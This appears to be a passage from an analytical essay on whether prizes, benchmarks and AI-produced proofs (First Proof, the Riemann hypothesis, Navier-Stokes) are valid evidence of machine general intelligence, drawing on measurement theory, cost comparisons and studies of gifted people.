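Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, asked for two more kinds of evidence. Convergent evidence is agreement between different measures of the same construct, and it counts for more when the methods have little in common. Discriminant evidence is a lack of strong agreement with measures of other constructs. Their classic example of failure is a test of social intelligence from the 1930s. Its sections on memory for names and faces, sense of humour and recognising mental states correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31. Each section correlated more strongly, at 0.31 to 0.48, with the matching section of a test of general mental alertness, so there was no evidence that the social intelligence test measured anything separate.

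A prize score may measure something too narrow to count as general intelligence. If an olympiad score reflects general intelligence, it should correlate with scores on benchmarks that contain no mathematics. If it correlates only with other mathematics tests, it measures mathematical skill. Even a strong correlation among people would apply to machines only under measurement invariance, the condition that a score means the same thing in both groups.

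### A good sign can be a poor scale

Even if a prize is a good sign of general intelligence, several features of prizes make them poor at ranking systems by it.

A competitor either wins a prize or doesn't, so the cut-off loses most of the information in the score. At the 2025 IMO, a student who scored the full 42 points got the same gold medal as a student who scored 35.

Prizes are also hard to repeat. Campbell and Fiske describe reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible. A psychologist can give an ordinary test to the same people again and see how much their scores change. A bounty pays out only once, so the win alone can't show whether the winner would usually succeed or got lucky.

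Olympiad medals depend on rank, so a performance of the same quality could earn gold one year and silver the next. A bounty goes to whoever finishes first, so a system that would have found the proof a week later gets nothing, though it may be just as capable.

For machines, the most serious gap is that a list of solved problems doesn't show which other systems came close, which failed completely and which were never tested. A proper scale would include all of them.

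### What a win is worth

Winning a prize with all these defects can still be strong evidence of general intelligence. The strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a system is to win if it has general intelligence than if it doesn't.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone gives a machine a 20 percent chance of having general intelligence, and that a machine with general intelligence would win the prize half the time, while one without it would win one time in 20. A win is then 10 times as likely if the machine has general intelligence (0.50 ÷ 0.05 = 10). The odds that it does start at 1 to 4 and become 10 to 4 after a win, so the probability rises to 10/14, or about 71 percent.

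Now suppose developers have learned to train machines narrowly for this prize, so that a machine without general intelligence wins 40 percent of the time. The ratio falls to 0.50 ÷ 0.40 = 1.25, the odds after a win are 1.25 to 4, and a win raises the probability of general intelligence only from 20 to about 24 percent. The winning proofs could be identical in both cases, but the win is weaker evidence here because a machine without general intelligence could more easily have produced them.

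A problem's difficulty makes a win better evidence of general intelligence only if it hampers narrow systems more than general ones. A harder problem makes a win less likely for every machine, but if it reduces the probability by the same factor for narrow and general systems, the ratio between the two probabilities doesn't change.

### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test questions or close variants in a model's training data. It pushes the ratio toward 1, because a machine that has memorised the answer will probably pass whether or not it has general intelligence.

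Keeping questions out of the training data is hard. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) describes how 11 mathematicians chose ten problems from their own unpublished work for the project's first batch, in February 2026, and encrypted the answers. They also tested leading models themselves. Howlett (2026), in *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, reports that only two of the resulting proofs were correct, and that a nearly identical proof of one of those two turned out to exist already. A sketch of the answer to another problem had survived in an archived copy of its author's website, but the models still couldn't fill in the gaps. Exposure to an answer therefore doesn't guarantee success, but it makes a success harder to interpret.

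Close variants of solved problems are more troublesome because nobody can say exactly how close is too close. For the second batch, Richard Schwartz of Brown University contributed a problem about Möbius bands that resembled a conjecture he had already proved in print. He expected a good graduate student who knew the earlier proof to solve it fairly quickly, and thought someone who didn't might need years. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava et al., 2026) reports that three of the four systems tested solved it, all by translating his earlier argument. Several answers reused his terminology and labels without citing him. The proofs were correct, but they are much stronger evidence that the systems can adapt a known argument than that they can invent one.

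But one system solved a problem about random processes in a way that differed from the human solution and impressed the referees. Bounties also have an advantage here, because a model can't have memorised a solution that nobody has published. Nobody had published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before November 2026, for example.

### Training aimed at the prize

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people start to aim at it. Cronbach and Meehl knew this problem from schools, and they borrowed a way to check for it from the psychologist Harold Gulliksen. A test is still a valid measure of intellectual functioning if coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork along with the test score, but not if it improves only the score.

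Training for a prize is fine in itself, and human olympiad contestants do little else for months. But the training also needs to improve something besides the chance of winning, and we can't tell from the prize whether it does.

Some tests are easier to train for than others. The answers to FrontierMath, a collection of several hundred very hard problems from the research group Epoch AI, are whole numbers or formulas. Abouzaid and colleagues point out that this lets a computer grade the answers, and that it also suits the problems to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Proofs written in Lean suit it too, because a computer can check them. Automatic checking makes mathematical results more trustworthy, but it also makes it easier to train a machine specifically to produce them.

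Companies also have commercial reasons to aim at well-known tests. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) recounts that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, and that OpenAI and Epoch AI kept this quiet until OpenAI announced its o3 model and advertised the model's FrontierMath score. OpenAI had access to some of the problems, and only a verbal agreement barred it from training on them. This doesn't show that OpenAI broke the agreement, but outsiders had no good way to check whether it had.

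Branford and Kraft also quote Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who said that the results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit". The team had used different models for different benchmarks. This especially undermines a claim of generality, because no single model had produced all the scores.

### Failures that nobody publishes

A company that announces a solution to a famous problem doesn't have to reveal how many other problems it tried its systems on, and this omission can matter as much as contamination.

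The invented machine that lacks general intelligence wins one time in 20, so its chance of winning at least once in 20 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. A machine with general intelligence, which wins half the time, is almost certain to win at least once. The ratio of these chances is about 1.6, compared with 10 for a single attempt. If a developer makes 20 attempts and announces only that its machine has won, the announcement should therefore raise a 20 percent belief that the machine has general intelligence to only about 28 percent.

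If the 19 failures were published along with the win, the complete record would instead be overwhelming evidence that the machine was the weaker one. We would expect one win in 20 from the weaker machine, and the stronger machine would almost never do so badly.

### First Proof as a remedy

First Proof addresses this by fixing the list of attempts in advance. If a system solves two of the ten unpublished problems in a batch, everyone can also see that it failed to solve the other eight.

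The first batch was an informal trial with loose controls. Most of its problems were lemmas, minor results used to prove a larger theorem, with proofs of about five pages. Anyone could work on them for a week. OpenAI attempted all ten with unreleased models, and human experts gave the models feedback as they worked. OpenAI judged six of its solutions probably correct, but mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that the method "leaves a lot to be desired", according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*.

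For the second batch, in June, the organisers ran every system themselves. They accepted only publicly available models, or software that calls such models. Each system had 24 hours to work on the ten problems without human help. Thirty specialist referees graded the answers, which were labelled with animal code names to hide which system had written them. At least two referees read each answer. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only repairs so routine that the referee would not have to check them. The organisers then published the problems, answers, referee reports, costs and logs.

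The third batch, in October, allowed proofs of up to 12 pages instead of eight. It also introduced negative marks for wrong answers, to encourage systems to submit nothing when they had no proof. First Proof (2026) gives the results and compares them with June's. ProofCouncil was the best system in both rounds. It is software from an academic team that has models from several companies work on a problem and check one another.

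| Batch | Systems the organisers tested | Solved by ProofCouncil | Solved by OpenAI's model alone | Solved by at least one system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 2 public models | – | – | 2 of 10 |
| June 2026 | 4 | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| October 2026 | 5 | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Some of the June answers were on the border between needing minor and major repairs, so Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, gave ProofCouncil six or seven and OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 Pro four or five.

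Each batch has only ten problems, and they are different each time, so a rise from seven to nine could easily be luck. The rise from two in February to nine in October is much too large to be luck, although some of it came from spending more on computing. In October ProofCouncil solved two more problems than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did on its own, but it cost $1,888 to run against Astra's $36, about 52 times as much. These costs are an important part of the record because each system, though it had to submit a single set of answers, could make as many private attempts within the 24 hours as somebody was willing to pay for.

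First Proof also published a complete failure, which a prize would not have recorded. One entrant in October used Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download. The attempt cost about $2,000, and every submitted answer contained major errors.

However, the organisers can't test a company's system without its cooperation, so models that companies keep to themselves go untested. In June OpenAI was the only large AI company to take part, and Howlett notes that Anthropic had donated money but entered no model. Anthropic supplied a system in October.

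First Proof is a much better measure than a prize, but it measures only the ability to prove well-posed statements. Solving nine out of ten problems therefore does not mean that a machine can do nine-tenths of mathematical research. The organisers of the June round first tried the problems on several leading models, none of which solved any of the final ten, so the problems were unusually hard for machines in that respect. They were still easy in the sense that a mathematician had already found the right question and knew that it had a fairly short answer. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding good questions and definitions at least as important as proving theorems, but in June they had no concrete proposal for testing that skill.

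### Whether any benchmark can be general

Replacing prizes with benchmarks that claim to measure broad abilities such as reasoning would not necessarily avoid these problems, because researchers have often built such benchmarks without checking what they measure. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from the proceedings of leading conferences up to 2024. About 78 percent of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53 percent offered any evidence of construct validity. In the 84 percent that compared results without statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty, readers couldn't tell a real difference between models from chance.

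Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 38 percent drew on human exams and other existing material. Reusing an exam increases the risk of contamination, and it can also distort the content in less obvious ways. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics contest that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers.

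These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers coded each of 46 papers independently, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a striking case from a study of benchmarks for AI agents, in which a program that did nothing passed 38 percent of the airline-booking tasks.

Better design could fix faults like these, but it would not answer the objection in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji et al., 2021). The title comes from a 1974 Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world. The museum sorts a few things into arbitrary categories and includes the rest through a door to the outside (Center for Digital Humanities at Princeton, *AI off the Rails*). Raji and colleagues argue that a benchmark for "general" ability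 is likewise a finite collection of particular tasks, and that calling it general doesn't make it so. The same would be true of any collection of prizes.

Being finite does not by itself discredit a benchmark, since an opinion poll of 1,000 people can represent a country of millions quite well. The poll works because the pollster knows what the population is and can draw from it at random. A general benchmark has no definite population to sample, because nobody has a list of all cognitive tasks or an agreed rule for how often each kind should come up. Cronbach and Meehl held that content validity depends on accepting such a population. The objection that benchmarks are finite is therefore a good one if it refers to this missing population, and it then rules out any claim that a benchmark covers general intelligence in the way a spelling test covers spelling.

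Scores on such tests can still be useful, because content is only one kind of evidence and several imperfect tests can be informative when they agree. Cronbach and Meehl thought that even low correlations between the questions on a test, if consistent, would support the idea of a general tendency behind them. Likelihood ratios lead to the same conclusion. Suppose a machine succeeds at three quite different tests, each with a ratio of only 2. If the results are independent once one knows whether the machine has general intelligence, the ratios multiply to 8, and a 20 percent belief in its general intelligence rises to about 67 percent.

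The result depends on that independence. If success on one test practically guarantees success on the other two, the combined ratio is still about 2, and belief rises only to about 33 percent. Reynolds warns that shared data or a shared model lineage can make evidence look independent when it isn't. An aggregate such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's overall measure of language models, can average out faults specific to individual benchmarks, but not faults they all share.

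The olympiad, the Millennium problems and First Proof all pose exact questions whose answers an expert or a program can check, and the winning systems come from a handful of companies or rely on their models. Because these mathematical prizes have so much in common, a fourth success after three adds little to the case for general intelligence. Success at an unfamiliar task of a very different kind would add more, even without a prize.

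## Who or what earned the result

The argument that a prize shows general intelligence assumes that the machine produced the prize-level result, but "the machine" could mean several things. It could be a model, meaning a single trained network, or that model plus tools such as a search engine and a program for running code. It could also be many copies of the model, along with the software that passes messages between them. Or people may have chosen the direction while the model did much of the work, in which case they earned the result together.

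A score depends on whether it is for a model alone or for a whole system. In the October round of First Proof, GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems by itself, and the multi-model system ProofCouncil solved nine. A software buyer may care only about what the whole system can do, but judging whether a model has general intelligence also requires knowing how it would have done on its own. That is unclear for the two most famous results of 2026.

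### The Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge's account of the Riemann proof is a four-page note, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in his newsletter, thezvi. The note's timeline covers about six weeks and begins on October 6, 2026, with an OpenAI announcement on a related method, so a rival company's work was part of the starting point. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, the breakthrough came on November 15, when several methods fitted together, and a more general version of the hypothesis followed a day later.

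Alpöge describes his part mainly as choosing where to look. He knew of a toy problem in which two quite different ideas worked together, and he steered Claude toward a real setting that resembled it. From there Claude did more and more of the mathematics and, he writes, "far outpaced me near the finish line".

He gives one example. The proof descends from Stepanov's method, which establishes a counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis for certain curves. The method builds a polynomial that vanishes many times over at every point to be counted. A polynomial can't have more zeros than its degree, even counting repetitions, so this limits the number of points. Repeated vanishing depends on derivatives, and whole numbers have no useful derivatives, so it has no obvious equivalent for them. The new proof imitates repeated vanishing with a chain of theta lifts, operations that carry a highly symmetric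 function from one group of symmetries to another. Claude suggested that a sum over the primes up to X would need a chain of about √X lifts, or about a thousand for the primes up to a million.

Credit is hard to assign even in this example. Maier reports that Alpöge credits Claude with the idea of using a chain. But in the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the toy problem "led us to examine chaining theta lifts", and only the chain's length is clearly Claude's suggestion. Human co-authors often can't say afterwards who thought of something first, but work with a model leaves a transcript that outsiders could check if they had access to it.

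Readers can accept the proof without settling who or what earned it. Alpöge released 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified them on four grounds. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis, which comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the files without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the final theorem was exactly the vetted statement. Several proof checkers, each built around a small program called a kernel that applies the rules of logic, accepted the proof. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (Hindustan Times) explains that using several kernels written in different programming languages helps because a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes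 a separate check at the University of Waterloo, which also found no errors.

Alpöge and an unreleased version of Claude proved the Riemann Hypothesis together. To credit Claude alone, we would need a reason to think it could have succeeded without him. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports Alpöge saying that he was "presenting the world with a complete argument" before mastering much of the surrounding mathematics, so he can't have supplied every step himself. But he did choose the right setting, which may have been the hardest step.

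Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked a research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, all of which failed. When Sumner told it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which are copies working on parts of the task, while he mostly sent encouragement. Claude did not prove the hypothesis, but it proved that at least 67.2 percent of the relevant zeros lie where Riemann predicted, up from 41.6 percent.

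Claude failed in August without a number theorist directing it and succeeded in November with one. This is only weak evidence that Alpöge's direction was necessary, because the second project also lasted far longer and could draw on OpenAI's October work. The model may also have improved between the two attempts.

### Navier-Stokes

Credit for OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof may seem easier to assign, since no single mathematician worked alongside the model for weeks. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company began on September 1, after hearing a rumour that two Millennium problems had fallen. It set an unreleased model to work on every Millennium problem still open and a few others. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. The group that found the proof ran roughly 10,000 agents at once and succeeded about 88 hours after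 the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean.

Staff intervened throughout. They told some groups of agents to prove that the equations always behave well and others to prove that they don't. They also added easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction). Nearly 100 agents solved that one in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier-Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and share them with the others.

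People made these decisions after seeing which approaches were working, although the head of a large laboratory does much the same, and perhaps software could have made them just as well. OpenAI also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model partway through, so the result doesn't belong to one fixed model even if we ignore the staff.

The result built on earlier work by mathematicians who took no part in the proof. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had combined an infinite sequence of well-behaved solutions into one in which the fluid's speed becomes infinite. Their construction needed an external force that was not smooth. OpenAI's proof met the Millennium problem's requirement that the force be smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description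 of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge had been following the same approach, with help from several companies' models, including OpenAI's. They released a proof for the Euler equations with a smooth force twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement. The rumour that had prompted OpenAI's effort turned out to be about them. Scientific American reported that Buckmaster alleged OpenAI had taken up the problem after learning that he and Alpöge were using a specific method on a related one, and that OpenAI denied this. OpenAI maintains that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It thinks de-identified data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it can't rule this out.

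That possibility weakens the protection against contamination that open problems usually offer, because mathematicians now type unpublished drafts into AI products. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) focuses on whether researchers can trust the companies with their discoveries. This is also a measurement problem, because an outsider can't tell whether a model found an idea or picked it up from a user. There is no public evidence that the model picked up the idea from a user in this case.

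Even the rumour may have helped. It was wrong about Navier-Stokes, but it gave OpenAI reason to think that problems of this kind were within reach and worth a great deal of computing.

### The Clay rules, and credit as a separate question

The Clay Mathematics Institute decides who, if anyone, receives a million dollars for each proof. It requires a two-year wait, publication and general acceptance, and has some discretion over the last two. A qualifying publication is normally a refereed journal with named editors and a process for experts to verify each paper. The institute may relax these publication requirements if experts advise that a solution is likely to be correct, which could help a proof that exists mainly as code. To judge acceptance, it may look at the articles, conferences and awards that the solution has attracted. If it decides to take a solution further, it appoints a committee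 of at least three people, including two experts in the field.

The Riemann proof is still early in this process. By December 2026 no journal had published a complete account that people could read, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The two-year wait starts only with a qualifying publication. On December 4 the Clay Mathematics Institute wrote that the proof had not yet reached "the required state of rigorous human understanding".

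The institute is still undecided. Claude presumably can't receive the money, because only a "person" is eligible. Waiting won't settle how much of a proof a person must have contributed, because the rules set no minimum. The institute could name Alpöge the sole winner or decide that he did too little. The rules also allow it to withhold the prize if it can't settle the attribution.

They are clearer about earlier ideas, since people whose earlier insights were crucial can share the award. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa would be strong candidates for a share of any Navier-Stokes prize. OpenAI has said it doesn't intend to claim that prize.

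Deciding who deserves credit for a result does not show how capable the machine is. Credit follows a field's conventions about originality and responsibility, but a measurement of capability has to include everything that affected the result, even help that deserves no credit. Sumner's messages to Claude, such as "believe in yourself", contained no mathematics, yet Anthropic thinks they helped Claude get past its initial doubt that it could make progress. Nobody would make him a co-author for that, but anyone measuring what Claude can do without help needs to know about it.

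Credit can also change without any change in the evidence. The paper on the August result lists Claude (2026) as its only author, and a footnote attributes the argument and its verification to the model. If Anthropic had put Sumner's name on the paper instead, the evidence about Claude's abilities would be the same.

### Comparison at equal resources

The claim that a machine did better than mathematicians also requires a common measure of effort. Finishing in 88 hours is very fast for a question that had been open for about 90 years, but 10,000 agents running for that long would use 880,000 agent-hours. A mathematician working 2,000 hours a year would need 440 years to put in as many. Agent-hours and human hours aren't equivalent either, since agents write much faster than people and may repeat one another's work.

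Financial cost is easier to compare. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the cost of the computing at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens (word fragments) on Navier-Stokes and about 300 billion across all the problems they tried. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier-Stokes tokens would cost $6.5 million. The $15 million figure is arguably fairer because it includes the Euler result that guided the Navier-Stokes work and the problems the agents failed to solve.

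Other projects used far fewer tokens. Anthropic gives a figure of about six billion for its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

| Result in 2026 | What people supplied | Agents | Time | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More zeros shown to fit the Riemann hypothesis (August) | The problem and encouragement | about 60 in the second attempt | a day and a half for the second attempt | 31 million |
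| Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean (September) | A known proof to follow | a team | a little under two weeks | about 6 billion |
| Navier-Stokes (September) | Choice of problems, prompts and redirection | about 10,000 | 88 hours, plus 17 for Lean | about 130 billion |

The token counts are only roughly comparable because the projects used different models. They also don't measure originality, since writing out a known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took almost 200 times as many tokens as discovering the August result.

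The length of a proof is an even worse guide to the effort behind it. Rubinstein reports that five days after Alpöge released his 17 million lines, Luke Sernau, Claude and colleagues at Anthropic posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines.

Parallel attempts can make a weak system look strong if something can pick out the right answer. Suppose a single attempt has one chance in 1,000 of finding a proof. With 10,000 independent attempts, at least one is almost certain to succeed, and Lean can identify it. Without a checker, somebody would have to read 10,000 answers, most of them wrong. OpenAI's agents shared their findings, so their attempts weren't independent and this calculation doesn't apply directly. Still, we can't infer one agent's success rate from what a team of 10,000 can do.

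Tools are easier to equalise, because mathematicians can use computers and the internet too. Energy is harder to equalise, and OpenAI's account doesn't include a figure for it. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so 40 years of thought takes about 7,000 kilowatt-hours. If electricity made up only a twentieth of a $5 million computing bill, at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the agents would have used 2.5 million kilowatt-hours, over 350 times as much. This is a guess, but the gap would still be large if it were off by a factor of ten.

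None of this shows that the machines lack general intelligence, since a system can be both expensive and intelligent. But if an ability appears only with 10,000 agents and a budget of millions, attributing it to the model that a customer uses for an afternoon would be misleading. According to thezvi's *AI #189*, OpenAI's October results included solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, at an average of three hours of computing per question on the company's Pro setting. These results are more informative because they give some idea of what the system can do at an ordinary cost, although the average could hide a few very expensive successes.

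### Human winners also have help

Asking all this of machines may seem unfair, since human winners also rely on teachers, colleagues and earlier work. Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture, turned down the Clay prize partly because he thought Richard Hamilton's contribution was no smaller than his own. People still treat the proof as evidence of Perelman's ability.

The objection holds for published work. Anyone could read Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers, but most people who read them still couldn't solve the Navier-Stokes problem. Using the papers shouldn't count against the agents any more than it counts against Buckmaster.

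An exam mostly separates contestants' work from their teachers'. Olympiad contestants may have had years of coaching, but the coach stays outside the exam room, and whatever the contestants learned is now part of their own ability. Training plays a similar role for a model. The amount of training matters a great deal under Chollet's conception of intelligence, but it doesn't create doubt about who or what took the exam.

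Help during the work can make a result a poor test of the participant who received it, even if the result is legitimate as research. If a coach had told a contestant which method to try on problem six, the organisers would not accept the score as the contestant's own. Alpöge gave Claude that kind of help, and OpenAI's staff gave it to their agents when they passed on the Euler solution. Research has no rule against such help, so neither project did anything wrong.

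A psychologist wouldn't estimate one mathematician's intelligence from a paper with two authors, at least not without seeing what else that mathematician had done. So the comparison with human collaboration doesn't support the premise that the machine produced the result, and it gives us a reason to be careful about human prizes too.

### What a report has to disclose

A Lean certificate is enough to show that some combination of people and machines proved a theorem. Before the result can count as a measurement of a machine, a report also has to disclose:

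- which version of the model did the work, and whether it changed along the way;
- the tools, the coordinating software and the number of agents;
- the time, tokens and cost of the whole effort, including failed attempts and abandoned problems;
- every message from a person after the work began, with enough about the sender to show what expertise went into it;
- the earlier work available to the model, including any unpublished work that may have reached it through training.

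Anthropic's report on the August result meets much of this standard. It gives the token count and the roles of the 60 subagents: two developed the key ideas, 13 contributed to them, 30 tried and failed to find new ones, 13 checked the arguments, and two helped write the paper. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* reproduces one subagent's transcript, so a reader can find the message in which the subagent wrote out a central argument. Anthropic also lists approaches that failed. But Anthropic published all this after a success, and a reader can't tell how many similar projects produced nothing.

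OpenAI's account of its Navier-Stokes work describes the scale well and is unusually open about the other problems the company tried. But it only summarises the staff's instructions, and an outsider would need the full prompts to judge how much mathematics they contained. OpenAI offered to show the prompts to Buckmaster and Alpöge.

A second run would be more informative than any of these documents. A company can keep a copy of a model from before a solution became public, cut it off from the internet and give it the same problem. It could leave out the mathematician's suggestions, or use 100 agents instead of 10,000. Nobody can do this with a person, who can't forget the answer. Repeating the Navier-Stokes project might cost millions of dollars, but the August result took only 31 million tokens, so a company could cheaply repeat it many times. If the model succeeded about as often without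 help as with it, that would be good reason to credit the model with the ability.

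## What expert prizes show about intelligence in people

Even when it is clear who produced a prize-level result, the argument from prize to intelligence still needs its second premise, that such results are strong evidence of general intelligence in people. To study this, some psychologists tested children and waited to see which of them became eminent, while others tried to estimate the intelligence of eminent adults.

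The two kinds of study can show different things, which are easy to confuse. Most prizewinners could be highly intelligent even if hardly any highly intelligent people win prizes. Similarly, very few tall people play professional basketball, even though nearly all professional players are tall. The premise requires only that most prizewinners are highly intelligent.

### Terman's gifted children

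In the 1920s Lewis Terman, the Stanford psychologist who had adapted Binet's test for American schools, began following a group of gifted children. According to Stanford Magazine's *The Vexing Legacy of Lewis Terman* (2000), his assistants searched Californian schools and found a core group of 643 children with IQ scores of at least 135. IQ scores average 100 with a standard deviation of about 15, so these children were in roughly the top 1 percent. Terman added recruits from other sources, including his own son and daughter, and by 1928 the group numbered 1,528.

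Two-thirds of the children in Lewis Terman's study of high IQ earned bachelor's degrees, ten times the national rate, and 97 earned PhDs. None won a Nobel Prize, but two boys who scored too low on the IQ test to join the study later did. William Shockley shared the 1956 physics prize for the transistor, and Luis Alvarez won the 1968 physics prize for his work on elementary particles.

Terman's failure to select any future Nobel laureates is weaker evidence against IQ tests than people often suggest. *Low base rates and a high IQ selection threshold prevented Terman from identifying future Nobelists* (Warne, Larsen and Clark, 2020) simulated his selection from 168,000 candidates and found that he was unlikely to pick a future laureate, mostly because Nobel Prizes are so rare and his cut-off was so high. By a rough calculation, two laureates among 168,000 candidates is a rate of one in 84,000.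 Even if children above the cut-off were 20 times as likely to win as the average candidate, a group of 1,528 would produce only 0.36 laureates on average, and about 70 percent of such groups would produce none.

The test may also have been the wrong one for these two boys. Lubinski and Benbow describe it as highly verbal in *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years*, and think a test of mathematical reasoning would have picked out both. The boys may still have scored well, since a child who scored 130 would have missed the cut-off despite outscoring about 98 percent of the population.

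We also can't tell how much of the success of Terman's subjects came from their intelligence, because he wrote letters of recommendation for them, helped several get into universities and had no comparison group.

### Mathematically precocious youth

Julian Stanley, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, started a better study in 1971. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has followed more than 5,000 people, most of whom took the SAT, an American college admissions test, at 12 or 13. The SAT was designed for students four or five years older, so it could distinguish between very able children who would all have scored near the maximum on a test for their own age.

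The scores predicted later academic achievement. Lubinski and Benbow report that 30 percent of the children who scored at least 500 on the mathematical or verbal section (about the top 1 in 200) had earned doctorates 20 years later, as had 50 percent of those who scored at least 700 (about the top 1 in 10,000). The rate in the general population is about 1 percent.

*Creativity and Occupational Accomplishments Among Intellectually Precocious Youths* (Wai, Lubinski and Benbow, 2005) looked only at children in the top 1 percent, 1,243 boys and 732 girls. The quarter with the highest mathematics scores later earned more doctorates and patents than the lowest quarter, and more of them won tenure at leading American universities. Differences in education don't fully explain such results. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* compares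 people with the same highest degree, in a sample of 1,586, and finds that those with higher scores at 13 were still more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication.

Extra ability therefore seems to help at every level, but even great ability does not guarantee high achievement. *Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) reports on 320 participants from the top 1 in 10,000 in ability. Fifteen percent held a patent and 7.5 percent had tenure at a research-intensive university, so the large majority had neither, and a patent is a much smaller achievement than a Nobel Prize. One participant in the wider study won the Fields Medal at 31.

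The most useful finding for the premise about winners is that children with extraordinary mathematical ability were usually very good with words as well. Some of the children in the top 1 in 10,000 for mathematics had much lower verbal scores, but those scores were still around the cut-off for the top 1 percent. Park (2007), in *Contrasting intellectual patterns predict creativity in the arts and sciences*, followed 2,409 participants and found that the balance between their mathematical and verbal scores at 13 helped predict what kind of creative work they did later.

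The study may exaggerate this. Almost all the children first had to score in the top 3 percent on an ordinary school achievement test, which could have excluded some who were brilliant at mathematics and unremarkable at everything else.

### Tests of eminent adults

Around 1950 the psychologist Anne Roe (1952) tested the verbal, spatial and mathematical reasoning of 64 of the most eminent scientists in the United States, all of them men chosen by panels of experts. Converted to IQ, the median scores were 166, 137 and 154, and the lowest were 121, 123 and 128. The blog post *Roe's scientists* (2013) reproduces an inventory of her papers that lists Luis Alvarez among the 64. Alvarez had scored too low as a boy for Terman's study but later belonged to this group with exceptionally high scores, although the inventory doesn't include his own score.

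The conversion to IQ is doubtful. Roe built her tests from difficult questions of the kind used in the SAT, and nobody knew how the general public would do on them. She estimated the IQ equivalents by giving the same questions to doctoral students who had also taken standard tests, and she warned that she had not checked the assumptions behind this method. The mathematics test was also too easy for the physicists, so their scores are missing. The figure of 166 deserves little weight. The broader finding is more reliable, because the lowest scores would still be above average even if the conversion made them ten points too high.

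Catharine Cox, a student of Terman's, tried to do the same for historical figures. Nautilus' *Your IQ Matters Less Than You Think* (2018), an extract from a book by the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, describes how she estimated the childhood IQs of 301 of them from their biographies. The estimates correlated moderately with how famous the person became. But Simonton points out that Cox often relied on early signs of the skill that later made the person famous. To that extent, she was correlating early achievement with later achievement, and her results may overstate the role of intelligence.

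### Restriction of range

If prizes reflect intelligence, we might expect the best experts in a field to be more intelligent than the merely good ones. We can check this in chess because players have numerical ratings based on their results. *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) combined 19 studies with 1,779 participants. Four broad abilities (reasoning about new problems, acquired knowledge, short-term memory and processing speed) had an average correlation of 0.24 with chess skill, so each accounted on average for about 6 percent of the variation in skill (0.24²). For full IQ scores the correlation was only 0.10, and the true value could be zero. However, that figure is based on six results, and excluding one group of elite young players raises it to 0.24.

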